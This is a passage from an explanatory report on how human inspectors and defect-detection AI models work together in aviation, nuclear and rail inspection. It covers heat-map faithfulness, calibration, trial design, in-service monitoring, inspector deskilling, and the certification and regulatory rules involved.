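Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Siemens experiment with other inspectors, but a sleep-medicine study by Kraft and colleagues provides some support. In one version of the AI help, scorers saw the AI's confidence scores, its threshold and the signals behind each suggestion. When they used this version to check their finished work, they identified individual disruptions about 30% better than with unexplained suggestions, although they took longer. The study had eight scorers and added several features at once, so nobody can tell which feature helped. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*,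 a review of medical studies, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects.

A shop also shouldn't choose a display by asking inspectors which one they trust. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) evaluates written explanations of heat maps, including one for circuit boards, by how well people feel they understand the maps and how much they trust them. Those measures are reasonable for training material, but Müller found that heat maps often raise trust without improving performance.

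### Whether a heat map shows what the model used

The Siemens heat maps marked where a board differed from a faultless one. Many other tools use a trained classifier and add a heat map afterwards, often with a method called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM weights each pattern detected in a late layer of the network by how strongly the classifier's score responds to it, adds the weighted patterns together and enlarges the result to fit the image. The map is coarse because the late layer has low spatial resolution.

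Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested whether such maps identify the pixels the model relies on. They trained four kinds of network to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They then blanked out pixels, starting with those the map ranked highest, and recorded how quickly the model's confidence fell. This gave a score between 0 and 1, where a lower score means the map was better at finding the pixels the model relied on.

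Grad-CAM maps scored between 0.43 and 0.53 on three of the networks. Maps built from the fourth network's attention weights scored 0.21. Two of the Grad-CAM networks were the most accurate of the four, with a balanced accuracy of 90%, but their maps barely correlated with the locations of the defects (0.04 and 0.02). One of them highlighted nearly the same patch in the upper left corner for every type of defect. An inspector who followed that map would search the wrong part of the wafer even when the classification was right.

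The scores also depend heavily on the test. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, the attention map went from best to nearly worst. A supplier who quotes a faithfulness score should therefore say how it was obtained.

They also tried the networks on photographs of 15 kinds of object and material, including metal nuts and leather. The map that overlapped best with the real defects did worst on the blanking test. So a map can show where a defect is without showing which parts of the image the model used, and it can show what the model used without showing where the defect is. An inspector deciding on a part mostly needs the location, but an engineer who suspects that the model has learned to recognize a lamp's reflection needs to know what the model used.

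The study had no human participants, its results on photographs came from one training run per network, and its wafer images were only 64 pixels wide, which puts coarse maps at a disadvantage. It doesn't show that heat maps on borescope images are equally poor. A shop can check its own heat maps by counting how often the brightest patch covers the defect in images with known defects. It should do the same for images the model gets wrong, since a sensible-looking map could persuade an inspector to accept the error.

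### What a score of 0.8 should mean

Inspectors naturally read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the damage is real. The score means that only if the model is calibrated. To check, a shop can collect all the flags with scores near 0.8 and count how many were real. If 80 out of 100 were, the model is well calibrated at that score, though with only 100 flags the true figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The shop then repeats this for other scores.

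Some scores aren't meant as probabilities. In the Siemens experiment, a quality score below 90 out of 100 suggested a defect, so a board that scored 85 was suspect, even though 85 looks like a good mark.

Calibration depends on how common defects are. Suppose half the areas in the calibration set were defective. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 that the damage is real. If defects become rarer but look the same as before, the new odds are

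new odds = old odds × (p_new / (1 − p_new)) / (p_old / (1 − p_old))

where p_old and p_new are the shares of defective areas in the calibration set and in service. The table gives the result for the same score of 0.8.

| Share of areas with a defect | Share of flags scored 0.8 that are real |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (calibration set) | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% |

An inspector who sees "80%" but finds that more than 99 of every 100 flags are false will soon ignore the number. The software can use the formula to display the corrected value, but the shop then has to decide whether "0.8%" will lead inspectors to dismiss real cracks. It may be better to show the corrected value beside the required action, such as an eddy current check.

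The formula fails when the parts change. If a new type of blade has cooling holes whose edges resemble cracks, its sound blades will score higher than sound blades of the old type, and adjusting for the defect rate can't correct this. The shop has to collect results for the new blade and calibrate again. A well-calibrated model can also be useless. If 1% of all areas are defective, a model that gives every area a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish defective areas from sound ones.

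### Warning that a case is unfamiliar

The score is a poor indicator that an image is unlike the model's training data. A classifier that can only choose between damage and no damage must split its confidence between the two, so it may give a very low damage score to a picture of the hangar floor.

The simplest safeguard is for the software to check the part number, probe, camera settings and material against a list of those in its training data, and block any part that doesn't match from passing. This catches a new engine type, but not an unusual coating of dirt on a blade type that was in the training data.

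The software can warn the inspector when an image is unlike those the model trained on. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. The software can store these lists for the training images, measure how far a new image's list is from the closest of them, and issue a warning if the distance is too large. Engineers set the limit using ordinary images that the model did not train on. If 1% of those exceed it, a batch of 10,000 ordinary images will produce about 100 unnecessary warnings. Engineers can also train several models separately and have the software warn the inspector when their scores disagree.

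All these methods detect unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers, so a model can miss a faint crack in an ordinary picture without triggering a warning. An image may also look unfamiliar because it shows a kind of damage nobody has seen before, so the software should never let an inspector dismiss a warning as a bad picture without taking a better one. Before relying on the warnings, a shop should test them on changes it expects, such as a dirty lens, a new lamp and a different blade type, and count how many of those images trigger one.

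After a warning, the inspector also needs information to help judge the part. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) suggest that when the AI lacks confidence, the screen could show similar past cases with both the AI's and the inspectors' labels. They developed the idea with companies in the automotive, aerospace and coating industries but haven't tested it. It seems useful for borderline cases, particularly if the past cases include the results of cutting up those parts. For an unfamiliar case, even the most similar past examples may be very different, and the inspector will learn more by examining the part.

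## Testing the inspector and model together, before and during use

After a shop has settled the order of work, the threshold and the display, it still has to test its inspectors and the model as a pair to find out how well the inspectors work with those choices. A supplier can test the model alone and report its miss rate, m, and the share of sound parts it flags, but not r or w, which describe what an inspector does after seeing the model's output. With the same model, r would be zero in a shop whose inspectors open only the flagged images, and might be 0.5 in one whose inspectors search every image.

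### Three results for every part

A useful trial tests the model alone, inspectors alone and inspectors using the model, all on the same parts. Testing the model alone takes one run of the software. For the other two tests, testers can divide the inspectors into two groups and the parts into two sets. One group inspects set A without the model and set B with it, and the other group does the reverse. No inspector sees a part twice, and every part is inspected both with and without the model. Half of each group should start with the model and half without it, in case practice or tiredness affects the second session.

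The table gives illustrative results for 300 flaws. One inspector examined each flaw without the model, and another examined it with the model.

| | Found, of the 270 the model flagged | Found, of the 30 the model missed | Total found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 270 | 0 | 270 (90.0%) |
| Inspectors alone | 231 | 12 | 243 (81.0%) |
| Inspectors with the model | 257 | 9 | 266 (88.7%) |

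Here w is 13/270, or 0.048, and r is 9/30, or 0.30. Without the model-only result, the testers would have reported a gain of almost eight percentage points and overlooked that the model found more flaws alone than with an inspector. Without the result for unaided inspectors, they would not know that these inspectors found 12 of the model's misses, compared with nine when the flags were on the screen. That could be a sign of automation bias, but a difference of three flaws could easily be chance. The trial also needs plenty of sound parts so that the testers can compare false calls in the same way.

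Test conditions should match ordinary work as closely as possible. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), a US Department of Defense handbook on measuring inspection reliability, advises testers to identify and include variables that affect detection but can't be precisely controlled in real inspections. It gives the operator as an example of a factor to evaluate. *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities*, from the FAA-sponsored AANC, describes an eddy-current experiment designed with human factors in mind because earlier probability-of-detection (POD) work had not fully addressed them.

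For a human-AI pair, this means using the production version of the software, the usual screens and the time the schedule really allows. Testers should draw the inspectors at random from the rota, including the night shift, because volunteers may be unusually good or keen on the tool. Interruptions matter too. Researchers at PNNL, a US government laboratory, studied the human factors behind an event at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant and suggested giving analysts a space free of distractions and letting them finish an interpretation without a break. If inspectors normally answer the phone between images, a trial in a quiet room will overstate how well they perform on the job.

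A realistic defect rate is the hardest condition to meet. If one image in 500 shows a defect, a trial with 300 flaws needs 150,000 images. At six seconds per image, reading them all once would take 250 hours. Most trials will have to use a much higher rate, so inspectors will probably miss a smaller share of defects than they do at work, as the radiologists did in the mammography experiment. A shop can still use such a trial to compare the three results with each other, then plant defects in ordinary work to measure how well the inspector and model perform together.

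### How many flaws the trial needs

NASA qualifies special inspection procedures with the 29-flaw test described earlier, according to *Optimizing Probability of Detection Point Estimate Demonstration*. Finding all 29 flaws supports a POD of at least 90% with 95% confidence. NASA's guidance on tests with fewer flaws applies to a method together with a specific inspector. By the same reasoning, an inspector who passed before the shop added a model would have to retake the test, because the method has changed.

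An inspector and model can pass this test together without showing how much the inspector contributed. A model that misses 10% of flaws will miss about three of the 29 on average, so the inspector may need to find only those three for a perfect score.

The US Air Force prefers trials that estimate the whole POD curve, according to the online handbook for AFGROW, a crack-growth program. The handbook states that flaws that inspectors are almost certain to find or almost certain to miss provide very little information in such trials. Estimating r leaves even more of the sample unused, because the estimate uses only the flaws that the model misses.

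At m = 0.10, a trial with 300 flaws yields about 30 misses. If inspectors find half of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.18

so the true r could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.68. With a model that misses only 2% of flaws, the same precision takes 1,500 flaws.

The other 270 flaws give a tighter estimate of w. If inspectors reject 5% of the correct flags, the margin of error is about 0.026. But an error in w affects nine times as many flaws as an error of the same size in r, so the extra precision helps less than it seems to. With r = 0.5 and w = 0.05, the review gains 15 flaws and loses 13.5, for a net gain of 1.5, with a margin of error of about nine flaws either way. The testers would need roughly 10,000 flaws to show that a review with these rates raises detection at all.

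Few shops will have that many, so a trial usually can't settle whether a good review beats a good model by a fraction of a percentage point, but it can expose a bad review. With r = 0.10 and w = 0.15, for example, the inspectors would find three of the model's misses and reject about 40 of its correct flags, a difference that a trial of this size would show clearly. A shop that mainly wants an upper limit on w can also use a test like NASA's. If inspectors accept 59 out of 59 correct flags, the shop has 95% confidence that w is below 5%. To show with the same confidence that w is below 1%, they would have to accept 299 out of 299.

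Having several inspectors read the same flaws helps, but less than the number of readings suggests. Ten inspectors who each examine the same 30 misses produce 300 readings. If these were independent, the margin on r would be about 0.06. But some cracks are hard for everyone, so the readings of one crack tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 300 readings are worth about 81 independent ones, and the margin is 0.11. Differences in skill between the inspectors would widen it further. (The correlation is illustrative.)

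### Choosing the cases the model misses

Testers can include more of the model's misses in a trial by first running the model on an archive of known flaws. Suppose the model misses 100 of 1,000 archived flaws. A trial with all 100 misses and 200 of the flaws it flagged gives a margin of error on r of about 0.10, compared with 0.18 for a trial with 300 flaws chosen at random.

The shop then has to calculate D with the archive's miss rate, because the trial's total is misleading. If r is 0.40 and w is 0.05, the pair finds 230 of the 300 selected flaws, or 77%, but D is 0.895 with the archive's m of 0.10.

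Selection can also change how inspectors behave, because the model now misses one flaw in three and some inspectors will notice. They may search harder, which raises r, or reject more of the model's flags, which raises w. Testers can avoid this by dividing the misses among enough inspectors. With 20 inspectors, each can see five of the 100 misses and 45 of the flagged flaws. The model then misses 10% of the flaws each inspector sees, and the group still covers every miss. Different inspectors can see the same flagged flaws, so the test needs more inspectors but no more flaws.

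An archive contains only flaws that somebody found. Cracks that both the model and every inspector missed may never have entered it, so r from an archive is probably too high. Including flaws that only a teardown or a different inspection method revealed reduces this bias. Testers should also be wary of choosing flaws because an inspector once missed them. People's answers vary, so a flaw that someone missed on a bad day will seem easier in the trial.

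### What European nuclear guidance requires

The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) publishes guidance that nuclear plants use to show that an inspection is fit for its purpose. Its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) combines a practical trial on test pieces containing known defects with a written technical justification that draws on physical reasoning, computer models, laboratory results and field experience. ENIQ wants both because a purely statistical proof often needs more defects than anyone can supply.

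An independent panel, called the qualification body, assesses the evidence. The qualification is valid only while the essential parameters, those that significantly affect the result, stay within defined limits. *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology* (Gandossi and Simola, 2007) explains that the process generally ends in a statement on whether there is high confidence that the inspection will achieve the required capability. This statement does not give a value for D, so a plant manager who wants one would need to get it another way.

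ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) applies this approach to models that analyse inspection data. It distinguishes four uses and concludes that the model needs qualification in all of them.

| Use of the model | What people examine | Why the model needs qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate screening of a person's analysis | All the data | Its results may influence the person despite the intended independence |
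| Alerts during a person's analysis | All the data | Its alerts influence the person |
| Replacement of part of the analysis | Only the areas it flags | It takes over responsibility for the areas it doesn't flag |
| Fully automatic analysis | Nothing | It does the whole job |

The third use already exists outside nuclear plants. *Tekoäly tarkastuksissa* ("AI in inspections"; Virkkunen, 2025) describes ultrasonic testing of hollow axles in which, since 2019, the inspector has looked only at the places the model marks, so r is zero.

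ENIQ requires developers to freeze a model before qualification, so it stops learning and always gives the same output for the same data. ASTM's guide to assisted defect recognition (2021) likewise covers only software that stays fixed after qualification. ENIQ suggests that a second copy could keep learning from new inspections in the background, as long as nobody uses its results until it has qualified as a new version.

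For conventional methods, ENIQ uses open trials to test the procedure and blind trials to test the operator. For machine learning, it recommends one blind trial because it considers the operator's role smaller. The trial should include flaw types scarce in the training data, and some flaws smaller than the required size, to show how much margin the model has.

Combining the trials makes sense for the software, since a developer who knows the test flaws could tune the model to find them. It is less convincing for the inspector and model together, because an inspector with a smaller role can still reject the model's correct flags. ENIQ's example of a qualification process includes a blind test for human analysts, but the guidance doesn't include comparing the analysts' results with the model's alone, or measuring r or w.

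### The first qualified use in a nuclear plant

In June 2025, the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use machine learning in a qualified ultrasonic inspection. According to ASNT's *AI Takes On Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing*, the Finnish company Trueflaw and the US research institute EPRI developed the system, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification. The inspection looks for cracks where metal tubes pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Each lid has 60 to 80 of these openings, and inspecting it produces the equivalent of four miles of data, in which a sign of a flaw may take up a quarter of an inch.

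EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes a test in which the model first had to find every known flaw in the blind samples. Analysts then reviewed the areas it flagged, with access to the rest of the data, and everyone who took the test passed.

This is a good way to keep out a poor model, but it can't measure r. If the model finds every flaw, the analysts have no missed flaws to recover. The article also doesn't give the number of flaws or any results for analysts working without the model, so readers can't tell whether analysts using the model did better than the model alone or analysts alone.

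During the first outage, the analysts distrusted the model and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident it was missing nothing, and at the second outage the plant relied on it from the start. A few days were probably enough to learn what its false flags look like, since it had flagged about 3% of the data in earlier field trials. But if the lid contained few or no real cracks, the analysts could not have established in that time that the miss rate was low. If they stopped searching the unflagged data, r fell towards zero between the two outages, and retesting the frozen model would not have revealed the change.

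### Research and practice in the United States

US nuclear researchers have tested another model from Trueflaw. In work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, ran it on ultrasonic scans of mock-up welds that join different metals. It found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 out of 40. Its precision was 44%, so more than half of the flags they scored were false. (They also give a "false call probability" of 44%, but no denominator for it.)

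The scoring left out repeated flags on the same flaw. When the model put four flags on a single crack, for example, the researchers counted one as a detection and discarded the other three. That is fair when counting detections, but an inspector would have to look at all four, so a shop that plans staffing from the published precision could underestimate the work.

The NRC intends this research to support its decisions on automated analysis in nuclear plants. So far the research covers only the model. Even if inspectors had reviewed the flags, three misses would have been far too few to estimate r.

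Aviation engineers often follow *MIL-HDBK-1823A*, which is non-binding guidance. A trial under the handbook aims to find the largest crack that an inspection can miss, which matters much more for safety than the smallest crack it can find. When an inspector and a model are tested together, this means looking closely at any large flaw that both missed, even if the average result is good.

*Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* (Lindgren, 2023) gives minimum samples for probability of detection (POD) curves: 60 flaws for a hit/miss trial and 40 for a trial that measures signal strength. At m = 0.10, 60 flaws would yield about six misses, so an estimated r of 0.5 would have a margin of error of 0.40.

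Lindgren also describes how the US Air Force tested the C-130 software mentioned earlier. The developers refined it on more than 2,000 representative inspection opportunities, from parts removed from aircraft and from mock-ups. They then validated the inspection process in a POD study before using it. In service, field teams checked that the data were good enough for the software to analyse, and an NDT engineer judged the suspected cracks. Lindgren gives no separate figures for the engineer, so we can't tell from this account how much the engineer's review contributed.

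### Monitoring the pair in service

A good trial result can go out of date. Virkkunen and colleagues point out that inspectors often fail when they retake a qualification test, and that qualified inspectors don't always perform in the field as they did in the test. A shop needs several ways to monitor the inspector and model together, because each method misses some problems.

**Planted defects** are the most direct way to estimate r and w during ordinary work. To measure r, some must be unflagged. If a shop plants two unflagged defects a week, it will have about 100 after a year, enough to estimate r with a margin of error of about 0.10. It can spot a serious problem sooner. If r is 0.5, inspectors will find one or none of ten such defects only about 1% of the time, so a result that bad should prompt an investigation.

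A shop can create an unflagged test case by removing the flag from a crack that the model found. Such cracks are probably easier to see than the ones the model misses, so testing with them may overestimate r. Archived cracks that the model missed are better, but inspectors may learn to recognize them if the shop reuses them often.

In **blind rereading**, a second inspector examines a sample of unflagged images without knowing the first result. This can find defects that both the model and the first inspector missed, but finding none is weak evidence that few were missed. In the earlier threshold example, the higher setting left 9,483 images unflagged, with an average of two defects among them. A second inspector rereading 5% of these images would have about a one in ten chance of being shown a defect, and could still miss it. Finding no defects in those 474 images would be consistent with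 a defect rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 60 defects among all the unflagged images.

Sampling more heavily from images that scored just below the threshold should turn up more defects. The shop has to correct for how often it sampled each range of scores, or it will overestimate the number of misses. This method will rarely find a defect that the model scored near zero, and rereading an image can't reveal a crack the camera didn't record.

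**Override and agreement rates** take almost no work to collect because the software already has the data, but they don't show who was right. At the higher threshold in the example, only 3.5% of the flags are real, so an inspector who rejected every flag without looking would be right about more than 96% of them. Almost complete agreement with a model could mean that the model is excellent or that the inspector has stopped checking. Changes in these rates are more informative. If an inspector who normally rejects 60% of flags starts to reject 95%, a supervisor should review some of those cases with them.

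Findings at later teardown come closest to the truth because mechanics can clean the part and examine it directly. But they arrive late, and the engines that shops disassemble aren't a random sample. An engine that comes in early because of a problem will probably have more damage than the rest of the fleet. A crack may also have grown since the inspection, so the shop should check the stored images before it counts a miss. Someone who knows where the crack is will find faint signs of it that nobody could reasonably have reported, so it is fairer to mix the old image with others and give them to an inspector who doesn't know the outcome.

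The false-flag rate can give an early warning that the parts or images have changed. ENIQ recommends monitoring it because an inspection has many more opportunities for false calls than for misses. If a model normally raises 500 false flags per 10,000 images, the count will usually stay between about 457 and 543 if nothing has changed. A shop would notice a rise to 600 in one batch of that size, but might need dozens of batches to notice a similar rise in missed defects.

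A low rate can still be misleading. In another part of Elen and colleagues' research, a neural network trained on saw cuts in a steel plate analysed scans of real fatigue cracks in a pipe. It raised no false flags, but it missed the crack in all 128 images that had one. Its accuracy was still 73%, because the other 352 images had no crack. A shop should therefore investigate a sudden fall in flags as well as a rise.

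**Rechecks after updates** should include the inspectors. In *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, Elen compared two 2025 versions of a supplier's weld model. The newer one found every flaw but had a higher false-call rate. For a shop, this could lower m but raise w, and the rise in w could outweigh the drop in m.

The apparent gain in detection may be due to chance. The older model in the weld test missed three of about 40 flaws, and its replacement missed none. If two equally good versions differ on just three flaws, all three will favour the same version a quarter of the time. A shop can compare versions on a locked set of known flaws, but it must not let the supplier train on them. It should also tell inspectors what has changed, because they may have learned to compensate for errors that the new version no longer makes.

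### Whether inspectors lose their skill

Inspectors who work with a model for years may get worse at finding defects without it. *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing* (Bertovic, 2025) lists skill degradation among the main challenges of AI in NDT, but no one seems to have published measurements of it in inspectors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced AI for detecting polyps. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to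 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The patients also differed between the periods, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In addition, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is below the earlier rate without it, although the gap could be chance. If only their unaided skill had changed, one would expect the AI to have made up for more of the loss.

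An inspection manager can't use this result to predict how much skill inspectors will lose. Doctors move the camera while searching, as a borescope inspector does, but someone who reviews stored images has a different task. Doctors in the study also found an adenoma in roughly one examination in four, which gave them regular practice at recognizing one. An inspector who rarely sees a crack gets much less practice, with or without a model, and might lose skill faster or have less skill to lose.

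A shop can measure whether its inspectors become worse at finding flaws on their own by testing them without the model before it introduces the tool and then once or twice a year. Each test should use different flaws of similar difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 74% in the share of flaws found, the shop needs about 770 readings in each round, for example 12 inspectors with 64 flaws each. It therefore can't expect to detect a loss this small in one person.

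Nobody has shown how much unaided work inspectors need to preserve their skill, but doing some regularly is a sensible precaution in the meantime. The shop could have inspectors examine a few engines each month without the model, then run it afterwards as a check. This would also show how many of the model's misses inspectors find when they work without its flags.

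## Who signs, and what the rules require

Only a person can release an aircraft to service. US and EU aviation rules specify who may sign the release and require a second check for some work. Regulators wrote these rules for people and are still working out how AI models fit into them.

### What a signature covers

In the United States, a mechanic who approves maintenance work signs the record and adds a certificate number. Under section 43.9 of the federal aviation regulations, the signature approves the aircraft or part for return to service only for the work described in the entry. Section 121.709 also requires airlines to have an airworthiness release or log entry. The person who signs it certifies, among other things, that authorized people made all the required inspections and that no known condition makes the aircraft unairworthy.

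In the EU, Regulation 1321/2014 governs continuing airworthiness. Certifying staff sign a certificate of release to service on behalf of an approved maintenance organization. People who carry out non-destructive testing need a qualification for each method they use, so the person who releases the aircraft is often not the inspector who read the ultrasonic scan, and may never see the scan.

A signature certifies that the right people did the inspection that the manual calls for. It can't guarantee that there are no cracks, because a crack that nobody reported isn't a known condition. Section 43.13 requires US maintenance staff to use the methods in the manufacturer's current instructions or others acceptable to the FAA. If those instructions require an inspector to examine every blade, buying the software doesn't by itself allow a shop to let a model clear half of them. The record should also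 describe what the inspector did, since "All blades inspected" is misleading if the inspector opened only the flagged images.

### When a second person must inspect

US airlines must list the work that needs a "required inspection", and the list must include any work that could endanger the aircraft if done wrongly. Under section 121.371, nobody may inspect their own work on these items. A mechanic who misread a torque value in the manual will probably check the bolt against the same wrong value, and one who remembers fitting a locking pin may not notice that it is missing.

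The EU regulation requires an error-capturing method after any critical maintenance task. The usual method is an independent inspection, in which one authorized person does or supervises the task and another qualified person checks it. The accompanying guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, describes this method and also allows the first person to reinspect their own work if unforeseen circumstances leave nobody else available.

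Both sets of rules mainly cover checks of work that someone has just done. Searching a blade for cracks is itself an inspection, and it usually needs a second inspector only if the manual or the airline's procedures require one. Many shops therefore use one human reader per part without breaking the rules.

A model can't perform a required inspection in the United States, because the regulation requires an appropriately certificated, trained, qualified and authorized person. The EU guidance also refers to a person, but the binding EU rule requires only an error-capturing method. A maintenance organization in the EU could therefore, in principle, propose a model and try to show that it works as well as a person. No regulator seems to have published such an approval.

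Where the law requires only one check, a shop can add a model without asking whether the model counts as a second inspector. But the shop shouldn't describe the model's check and the inspector's as independent if the inspector sees what the model flagged before deciding.

### What EASA has published

EASA (2026) classifies aviation AI by what it leaves to people. A Level 1 system helps a person gather information, analyse it or make a decision. At Level 2, also called human-AI teaming, the system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, the system operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

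By these definitions, a tool that draws boxes for an inspector who examines every image is probably Level 1. If the shop lets the same tool clear half the images, it starts to look like Level 2, although the model hasn't changed. A shop should therefore classify how it uses a tool, and recheck the classification whenever it changes the order of work.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, known as Concept Paper Issue 2, includes a use case on detecting damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermographic images. The paper's use cases are demonstrations that apply the guidelines only in part, so a supplier can't present the damage-detection example as an approval of its product. EASA says the paper is neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

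The table shows which of the main documents are binding.

| Document | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation 1321/2014 on continuing airworthiness | In force | Binding |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| Rule proposal NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal |
| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |

NPA 2025-07 proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the rules for individual fields, but its September 2026 summary of recent work doesn't list one. The project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include 1321/2014 among the regulations EASA intends to amend, so maintenance organizations will be affected eventually. The proposed Issue 3 (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more kinds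 of AI.

In the September summary, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organization relies on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

An inspector who opens every flag has checked the flags, but the model's output also includes its silence about every other image. If nobody searches those images, the shop is relying on unverified output. Even an inspector who does search them may not be verifying them independently if the flags are already on the screen. The summary doesn't settle this, and it is a conference paper with no legal force, so a shop should ask its own authority. (The previous section covers how to qualify such a tool.)

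### How Article 14 reaches aviation and rail

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

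Awareness is the weakest of these safeguards, since in the experiments described earlier, telling people that an aid can fail did little to make them check it. The authority and support required by Article 26 probably help an inspector more.

Neither article applies directly to AI that falls under EU aviation or rail product law, which the Act amends instead. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI "safety components". Article 106 does the same for rail. NPA 2025-07 is part of EASA's response. It is unclear whether crack-detection software used only in the workshop counts as a safety component of an aircraft.

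The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most duties for high-risk systems start later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in road traffic or electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses might include some tools for bridges or power plants. Regardless of these dates, an aircraft maintenance shop would have to follow Article 14 only once the aviation rules incorporate it.

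### The FAA's position

The FAA seems to have no maintenance rule specifically for AI, so its ordinary rules on signatures, methods and required inspections apply. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for AI in aviation, not requirements for repair shops. One principle is to avoid treating AI as if it were a person, which is consistent with holding people and companies responsible. Another is to distinguish systems that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use.

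A US shop that wants a model to replace part of an inspection must follow the usual routes to approval. Either the manufacturer puts the method into its instructions, or the shop shows that the method is acceptable to the FAA.

### Fewer visual inspections on US railroads

The US railroad regulator has gone further and let railroads replace some human inspections with automated ones. Federal rules require inspectors to look over most busy track twice a week. Automated track inspection uses lasers and cameras on a locomotive or railcar to measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and their alignment. The system compares these measurements with fixed limits, so it doesn't need machine learning, but it raises the same question of how much human searching a machine can replace.

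In April 2025 the railroads' trade association asked to cut visual inspections to twice a month on track that a geometry car measured every month. It also asked for up to 72 hours to deal with defects. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025) published a letter objecting that passenger trains and trains with hazardous cargo could run over a known defect for up to three days.

On 5 December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request in a five-year waiver. Railroads may reduce visual inspections to one a week if they measure the track at least monthly. They must act on the most serious geometry defects immediately and on all others within 24 hours. They must also return to the normal inspection schedule if they find more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, or more than 0.1 of the serious ones. (A defect is serious in this sense if trains have to slow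 down by two or more speed classes.)

The waiver also requires a qualified employee to examine the data. Every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless that employee judges it to be an error, such as a false spike where two rails cross. Someone must then measure each defect on the track. Treating these readings as defects by default should help keep w low.

But the reviewer's decisions also affect the railroad's score. A rejected reading doesn't count toward the limit of 2.0, and nobody has to check it on the track. The 24-hour clock starts only when the reviewer has validated the data, although the railroad must validate it promptly. A railroad close to the limit therefore benefits if its reviewers reject more readings. The agency can guard against this by running its own measuring cars over the same track and comparing the results.

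Averages can also hide a bad stretch, because railroads calculate the rates over groups of lines that they propose themselves. Suppose a group has 900 miles of track with 1 defect per 100 miles and 100 miles with 8 per 100. The average is 1.7, so the whole group qualifies for fewer visual inspections, including the stretch with four times the permitted rate. (These figures are illustrative.)

### What the railroads' figures show

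The railroads' best evidence is about track geometry. An Associated Press report in The Hill, *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, describes a two-year BNSF test in which manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while automated measurement with fewer visual inspections found 4.54. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* cites the trade association's research subsidiary, which analyzed pilot programs at six railroads and found that defects fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles inspected.

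The first comparison treats a high number as success because the machine found more defects, and the second treats a low number as success because the track had fewer. Both can be right, but part of the fall could come simply from testing more often. If three defects form per 100 miles each quarter and crews repair every one they find, a quarterly run finds three per 100 miles and a monthly run finds one. The track is deteriorating just as fast. (Passengers still benefit, because each defect stays in the track for less time.)

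Union Pacific's *What Data Shows About Modern Track Inspections and Rail Safety* (2026) reports that automated inspections have found more than 200 geometry defects on the railroad's waiver routes since March, five times as many as visual inspections found. It also reports no track-caused derailments on those routes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because derailments are rare. Zero derailments in just over five months is consistent with an underlying rate of up to about seven a year (the upper 95% limit).

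### What the union's figures show

The track inspectors' union, BMWED, supports more automated measurement but opposes using it to reduce visual inspections. It argues that the machines can't detect most defects, such as rotten ties, loose fasteners or washed-out ground. As evidence, it cites counts from data that BNSF and Union Pacific submitted before starting under the waiver.

| Railroad | Found by inspectors, all types | Found by inspectors, geometry only | Found automatically |
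| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

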